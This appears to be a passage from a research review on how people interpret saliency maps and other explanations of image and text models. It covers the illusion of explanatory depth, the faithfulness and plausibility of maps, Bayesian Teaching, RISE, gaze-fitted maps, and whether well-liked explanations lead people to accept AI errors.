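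People carried their impressions of the AI from one task to the next more than they carried the facts about its performance. Once the analysis controlled for what a person believed at the end of one task, the AI's actual accuracy in that task did not help predict the person's opening estimate in the next (p = .459). Someone viewing saliency maps might similarly judge a model's pedestrian detections by its vehicle detections, even though the model is much worse at detecting pedestrians.

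Slow revision alone cannot explain the results of Qi and colleagues. People who revise too slowly still move towards the truth, but the participants who trained on street scenes changed their predictions without getting measurably closer to the detector's pattern of successes and failures. They had to learn which kinds of picture the detector handles badly, which is harder than estimating a single percentage.

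### Feeling that one understands

Someone whose general picture of the model is wrong has little reason to correct it if she thinks she understands the model. People overrate their understanding of complex things, a tendency Rozenblit and Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. They found that people rated their understanding of everyday devices lower after trying to explain them.

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for the illusion in people learning about a model that predicted whether borrowers would fail to repay a loan. Participants saw 16 loan requests in a table, with red shading on the entries that raised the predicted risk and blue on those that lowered it. The shading came from SHAP, which takes the difference between one prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the features. The shaded table is similar to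 a saliency map, but it shows seven named features.

The researchers ran the study with 40 people guided by a moderator and 107 people online. Participants explored the table for up to ten minutes. They could view as many new sets of requests as they liked and make up their own requests to see what the model predicted. They then described in writing how the model worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and saw their results. After each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7, where 4 meant knowing the relative importance of the features and 7 meant also knowing how they interact. The online group also rated their understanding at the start, when they had seen only the predictions. The table shows the averages.

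| | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing a description | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made the online participants feel that they understood the model better (p < .01). But on average, people answered only 2.85 of the eight questions correctly with a moderator and 2.66 online, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Everyone had seen explanations before taking the test, so the scores don't show whether the explanations helped.

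With a moderator, 48% of participants lowered their rating after writing their description, as the original theory predicts. Online, only 25% did. The online average did not fall significantly until people saw their results, when 67% lowered their rating. Online participants spent less time on the description (6.7 minutes versus 10.9), so trying to explain a model may expose gaps in understanding only if people put effort into it. The drop after people saw their results may also be disappointment at a low score, because it left the online group's rating lower than before they saw any explanations.

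Six of the participants who had a moderator thought aloud while exploring, and their comments show how people generalise from single cases. They tended to start from an entry with unusually strong shading, then compare it with similar requests or change one value at a time. One concluded that credit history affected the prediction independently of everything else, but then saw an exception in a new set of requests. Some participants remembered a surprising effect as a fragment, such as "self-employed in rural areas are high risk", and overlooked another feature that also mattered, such as gender. Several found it hard to judge whether an odd case was an exception or a sign of a general rule.

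These people could sort the table by any feature and test their ideas on invented requests. Viewers of saliency maps can usually do neither, and they have to identify the features themselves. Qi and colleagues suspect that their participants had a similar illusion about the vehicle detector, but they measured only participants' predictions, not how well participants thought they understood the detector.

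## Choosing maps by how people will interpret them

People misread saliency maps in fairly regular ways, so a developer could try to predict what viewers will conclude from each map and choose the ones that lead them to the right conclusion. The developer must also decide what the right conclusion is, because people can find a map convincing even when it contains no information about the model.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

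In *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measure a map's faithfulness to the model separately from its plausibility to people. For faithfulness, they use the deletion test described earlier and its reverse, which inserts the marked areas step by step into a black picture. These tests don't require human participants. For plausibility, they compare the map with a record of where people looked during the same task, which can be done without access to the model.

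A saliency map can represent a model accurately and still lead people to misjudge its output. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, by Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022), gives the example of a photograph of a man with a fish. When Zhang and colleagues blurred the photograph, a classifier fine-tuned on blurred images still gave the label "fish" a probability of 94%, but its Grad-CAM map marked the man or the background. They accept that such maps show which parts of the blurred photograph are important to the network's prediction, but warn that people may think a correct label is wrong because the map looks wrong.

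The table uses the same scene with invented models, all of which answer "fish" unless stated otherwise.

| | Plausible map | Implausible map |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful map | The model uses the fish's scales, and the map marks the fish. A viewer may wrongly conclude that the model uses its shape. | The model uses the man's pose, and the map marks the man. A viewer may wrongly reject a correct label. |
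| Unfaithful map | The model uses the man's pose, but the map marks the fish. A viewer correctly predicts "fish", for the wrong reason. | The model uses a shadow and answers "dog", but the map marks the sky. A viewer who finds this odd correctly predicts an error. |

The false belief in the lower left cell does no harm until the model receives an image of the man in the same pose without a fish. The viewer then expects a different label, but the model still outputs "fish".

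### Whether a map depends on the model at all

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), is the best-known demonstration that some maps are unfaithful. The researchers replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps. Random weights destroy what a network has learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change. Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change, but Guided Backpropagation maps stayed much the same even after the upper layers were randomized.

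Guided Backpropagation mostly traces edges, which are in the picture whatever the network has learned. A clean outline of a bird looks very plausible as an explanation, so a viewer could easily take it as proof that the network recognises birds. The method still did best on four of the seven metrics in the 2025 comparison by Kares and colleagues.

Passing this check is only a minimum, because a map can change with the weights and still mark the wrong place. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, used Grad-CAM partly because it had passed, and asked whether models that behave alike also have similar maps. They froze six pretrained image networks and trained a small add-on for each to predict how authentic people find AI-generated pictures, training each add-on ten times from different random starting points.

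The ten versions of a network usually had similar maps, with average correlations between 0.78 and 0.99 for Grad-CAM. Freezing the networks made this similarity easier to achieve. But for the two least consistent networks, the top 5% of pixels in two maps shared less than half of their combined area. Someone who looks mainly at the deepest red areas could get different impressions from two versions that make similar predictions.

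Maps from different networks agreed only weakly. When the researchers made the maps by covering patches of the picture and recording how the prediction changed, the average correlation between two networks' maps was near zero, except for two closely related networks (0.35). Yet some of these networks predicted people's ratings about equally well. For example, Barlow Twins and DenseNet161, two of the best, had correlations of 0.62 and 0.63 with the ratings.

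This disagreement does not prove that any of the maps is unfaithful, since two networks can reach the same answer from different evidence. VGG16 and VGG19, which are closely related, seem to have done this. They predicted authenticity almost entirely from features that go with image quality, yet their Grad-CAM maps were among the most stable. A stable map therefore does not show that a model uses the feature its developer intended. Re Depaolini and Hasson did not test viewers, but their result matters for choosing maps because a map that helps people predict a model's output may still mislead them about how the model reached it.

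### Teaching a simulated learner

Bayesian Teaching, the method Yang and colleagues used to choose explanations for their 2021 experiment, treats an explanation as a lesson. A good teacher picks examples by working out what a pupil would conclude from them. The method does the same in four steps:

1. Set the target, which is the label the model gave to a picture, whether right or wrong.
2. Build a simulated learner, a program that stands in for the person who will see the explanation.
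3. Show the learner many possible explanations and record how strongly each one leads it to the target.
4. Favour the explanations with the highest values.

In the experiment, an explanation was a set of four training pictures, two from each of the possible categories. Suppose the model has called a barn with a weathervane a "flagpole". The learner compares the picture with both pairs of examples:

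L = fit to the flagpole pair / (fit to the flagpole pair + fit to the barn pair)

L is the learner's probability for the target label. The fit is high when the picture's features, as ResNet-50 computes them, lie close to those of the two examples. One set of four might have fits of 0.70 and 0.18, which gives an L of 0.80. Another, with less typical flagpoles and a barn that looks very like the picture, might have fits of 0.09 and 0.88, which gives 0.09. The teacher then chooses a set with the probability

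P(set) = L(set) / sum of L over all possible sets

If these two sets were the only candidates, the teacher would choose the first 90% of the time.

There were about a hundred billion possible sets, so Yang and colleagues searched up to a million combinations and selected sets directly by L. They showed one group of participants only sets with an L above 0.8, which they called helpful. The other group saw sets with L values spread evenly from 0 to 1, so some were likely to mislead.

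The simulated learner, which was meant to represent people, was the classifier itself rather than a model based on human data collected for the purpose. It extracted features in the same way but had only four pictures to learn from instead of about 100,000. Yang and colleagues justify this by pointing out that ResNet-50 predicts human labels well. However, the learner starts with no preference for either label, so it lacks the belief projection found in the experiment, in which participants strongly favoured the label they would have given themselves.

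### From examples to pixels

The same reasoning leads to RISE if the teacher shows parts of one picture instead of whole training pictures. Each mask now counts as a possible explanation, and its value is the model's score for the target label when only the unmasked pixels are visible. The saliency map is the average of the masks, weighted by these scores:

map = sum of (mask × score) / sum of scores

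The two-patch example used earlier to explain RISE shows that the result is equivalent. The model scored 0.9 with both patches visible, 0.8 with only A, 0.1 with only B and 0 with neither. Patch A gets (0.9 + 0.8) / 1.8 = 0.94, and patch B gets (0.9 + 0.1) / 1.8 = 0.56. RISE gave them 0.85 and 0.50. The ratio is 1.7 in both cases, and it is always the same if every pixel is visible equally often, because

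Bayesian Teaching value = RISE value × share of masks showing the pixel / average score

Yang and colleagues average the masks instead of choosing the best one because a single mask can be too narrow. In a picture of seven goldfish, a mask that reveals any one fish would lead the learner to infer the label "goldfish", but the average marks all seven.

This derivation gives RISE a rationale as a kind of teaching, but the learner is again ResNet-50, and its input is a picture with parts missing. A person sees the whole picture under a layer of colour and has to work out what the colours mean. The formula doesn't represent that step. The maps in the 2021 experiment were therefore chosen for what they would teach the network, and any benefit to people is not evidence that modelling the viewer improved the maps.

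### How well the simulated learner predicted people

The example pictures test the idea better because Yang and colleagues deliberately varied how helpful they were. Helpful examples roughly doubled the odds that people predicted the model's correct labels, but did not clearly help with its errors. The values of L for individual sets showed the same pattern. When the model was right, an L of 1 instead of 0 was associated with about twice the odds of a correct prediction (β = 0.77), enough to raise someone's accuracy from 70% to about 83%. L did not predict accuracy when the model was wrong (β = −0.01, p = .89).

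Yang and colleagues conclude that the method distinguishes explanations that improve people's predictions from those that impair them. The results support this only when the model's label is correct, which is where people need the least help. To teach an error, the examples must make a barn look like a flagpole to someone who can see that it is a barn. This works on a learner with no prior belief about what the image shows, but apparently not on people. For correct labels, good examples may only have helped people recognise unfamiliar things, such as breeds of terrier, without teaching them anything about the model.

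The researchers also tested whether people prefer the helpful examples. They showed 74 people 67 pictures, each with its category and two pairs of examples, and asked which pair had influenced the AI's decision more. People chose the helpful pair over a random one 53% of the time and over one selected to mislead 64% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The preference was stronger for unfamiliar categories.

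Participants could have made these choices by picking the examples that looked most like the picture, as the learner roughly does. Both tests concerned whole pictures. The same averaging formula produced all the saliency maps shown to participants, so the experiment never compared a map selected for its effect on viewers with one that was not.

### Maps fitted to human attention

A more direct way to account for viewers is to make maps look like what people would have marked. Liu and colleagues' method starts from the same feature maps and gradients as Grad-CAM, then learns how to weight and smooth them so that the finished map resembles human gaze as closely as possible. Its adjustable parts are simple enough for the researchers to inspect.

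The fitted maps were more plausible for both types of model, but they were more faithful for object detectors and less faithful for image classifiers. The detectors' ordinary gradient maps were noisy and generally less faithful than a record of where people looked when searching for vehicles, so human gaze could help remove the noise. A classifier can rely more on the background, so shifting its map towards the object is more likely to hide something the classifier used.

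Zhang and colleagues retrained the classifier as well as adjusting its maps. They trained a network on blurred pictures to produce both the right label and a Grad-CAM map like the one an ordinary network produces for the sharp picture. They call a map faithful if it resembles the sharp picture's map, which is closer to what this report calls plausibility. The new map might still be faithful in the usual sense if the retraining taught the network to use the fish. But a network can also learn to produce the desired map without changing what it relies on, and we can't tell which happened from the map's resemblance to another map.

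In one study, 32 participants marked the important parts of ten sharp pictures on a grid, then rated three maps for each picture from 1 to 10 by how well the map represented the label. For blurred pictures, the retrained network's maps averaged between 6.0 and 7.2, depending on the blur, and the ordinary network's maps between 3.1 and 5.0. Maps of the sharp pictures scored highest, at 7.8. So participants gave the best ratings to maps that explained the model's response to a different version of the picture. Because they were asked how well the map represented the label, they were judging whether it marked the right object, and their ratings are little evidence of whether they understood the model. In a second study, Zhang and colleagues report that the retrained network's maps also made people better at checking the AI's labels.

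Collecting human gaze or markings for every new picture is expensive, but a program can estimate them instead. Yang, Zheng and colleagues, in *HSI*, trained one on the eye movements of people who were explaining why a picture deserved its label. They chose this task because, in a pilot study with 20 people, gaze was more concentrated when people explained a label than when they just looked at the picture. The program predicts where a person would look from a new picture and its label, without access to the model whose maps it is used to judge. RISE's maps matched these predictions more closely than those from Grad-CAM or Guided Backpropagation.

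### Simulated users and theories of mind

A simulated user is meant to predict what people can do with a map, not just whether it looks right to them. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) train an algorithm on the information a person would get, such as pictures with their explanations, and have it answer the question the person would face. They report that these simulations identified which explanations would help people with forward simulation, counterfactual reasoning and finding faults in a model.

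A failure in such a simulation is more informative than a success. If an algorithm with thousands of training cases can't predict what a model will do from its maps, the maps probably don't contain the necessary information. If it can, it may be using a faint pattern that no person would notice. Like the learner in Bayesian Teaching, a simulated user that is too capable doesn't make the mistakes that people make.

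In *Towards the Next Generation Explainable AI that Promotes AI-Human Mutual Understanding*, Hsiao and Chan (2023) propose that explanation systems should have something like a theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes. The system would estimate how the user does the task herself and what she believes about the AI's strategy. It could then explain only how the AI's actual strategy differs. A user who already expects a detector to look at wheels would not need a map of wheels, but she might need one for a pedestrian the detector found by his shadow. This is an untested research proposal, and it depends on measuring beliefs that people often can't state accurately.

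### Persuasion without information

The main objection to fitting maps to viewers is that the maps may persuade people without informing them. A map that perfectly imitated human markings would depend only on the picture and the label, so it would be the same for a classifier that recognises wolves as for one that recognises snow. No viewer could use it to tell the two classifiers apart. But it would look sensible every time, and people tend to trust labels whose maps look sensible.

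*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, by Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), comes close to testing such maps. Each of the 136 participants judged whether eight answers to questions about a short text were correct. Half of the answers were wrong, but the experimenters did not tell participants how many errors to expect. Some participants saw the text with words highlighted by one of two attribution methods applied to BERT, a language model from 2018. Others saw highlights that people had made in an earlier round to explain their own answers, so these highlights contained no information about any model. The experimenters told everyone that the answers and explanations came from an AI.

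Participants rated the human highlights as more helpful than the machine ones, by 1.2 points out of 5 in the comparison with Integrated Gradients. But they found the human highlights no more helpful than a plain highlight of the answer. The table shows how often each group judged the answers correctly.

| What participants saw | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 79.2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 80.8% |
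| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 72.5% |
| Human highlights | 71.9% |
| Only the answer highlighted | 71.7% |

The differences are not statistically significant (p = .28), so the study doesn't show that human highlights made people worse at judging answers. With about 15 people in each group, it could easily have missed a real effect. Pafla and colleagues rely instead on correlations. Participants who found the explanations more helpful tended to judge fewer answers correctly (r = −0.26), as did those who trusted the AI more (r = −0.38). They argue that a good explanation of a wrong answer can lead people to accept the answer, which they call the dilemma of AI errors.

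The correlations partly reflect the study's design. Across all the groups, participants accepted 95% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones, so nearly all their mistakes came from accepting wrong answers. Anyone who trusted every answer would have scored 50% here, but 90% with an AI that was right nine times in ten. The direction of causation is also unclear, since someone who has already accepted a wrong answer will probably find the highlights that support it helpful. The study does show that helpfulness ratings are a poor guide for choosing explanations, because the highlights people rated as more helpful gave them no measurable advantage in finding errors.

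Pafla and colleagues suggest that people judge a map by whether it marks the words they would have marked themselves, and call this explanation confirmation bias. The researchers noticed the same habit in themselves when they checked the machine highlights before the study. The bias resembles belief projection, but it applies to the explanation instead of the answer. A developer who selects maps by people's ratings would therefore favor maps that mark the words people would have marked.

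A defender of Bayesian Teaching can reply that the method aims to help viewers predict the model's actual output, including its errors, and never to win their approval. If the model calls a barn a flagpole, the best explanation leads the viewer to expect "flagpole" while she still knows that the picture shows a barn. An explanation that persuaded her the label was correct would teach her something false about the picture, and one that persuaded her the model recognizes barns as she does would lead her to expect "barn".

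This answers the objection only in part, because an unfaithful map can also lead a viewer to the right output. The earlier viewer gives "flagpole" a probability of 0.20 before she sees a map. If the model answered "flagpole" because of a bright sky, a faithful map marks the sky, which resembles neither of the explanations she would have given, so her belief stays at 0.20. A false map that marks the weathervane could raise it to 0.53. A teacher who cares only about the output would choose the false map, and the viewer would then believe that the model uses thin upright objects.

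The target also has little use when the viewer can already see the label, as she usually can outside an experiment. It is then more useful for her to learn what the model would do with other pictures. If the target includes the model's answers to altered pictures, the false map loses its advantage, because it leads the viewer to expect a different label when the weathervane is covered, but the model still answers "flagpole".

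A developer could also first reject unfaithful maps, using deletion tests and tests that randomize the model's weights, and then use a simulated viewer to choose among the rest. For object detectors, these two steps might rarely conflict, since the maps that Liu and colleagues fitted to human gaze also became more faithful. For classifiers, the developer would sometimes have to show people a map that looks wrong to them and explain why the model used that part of the picture.
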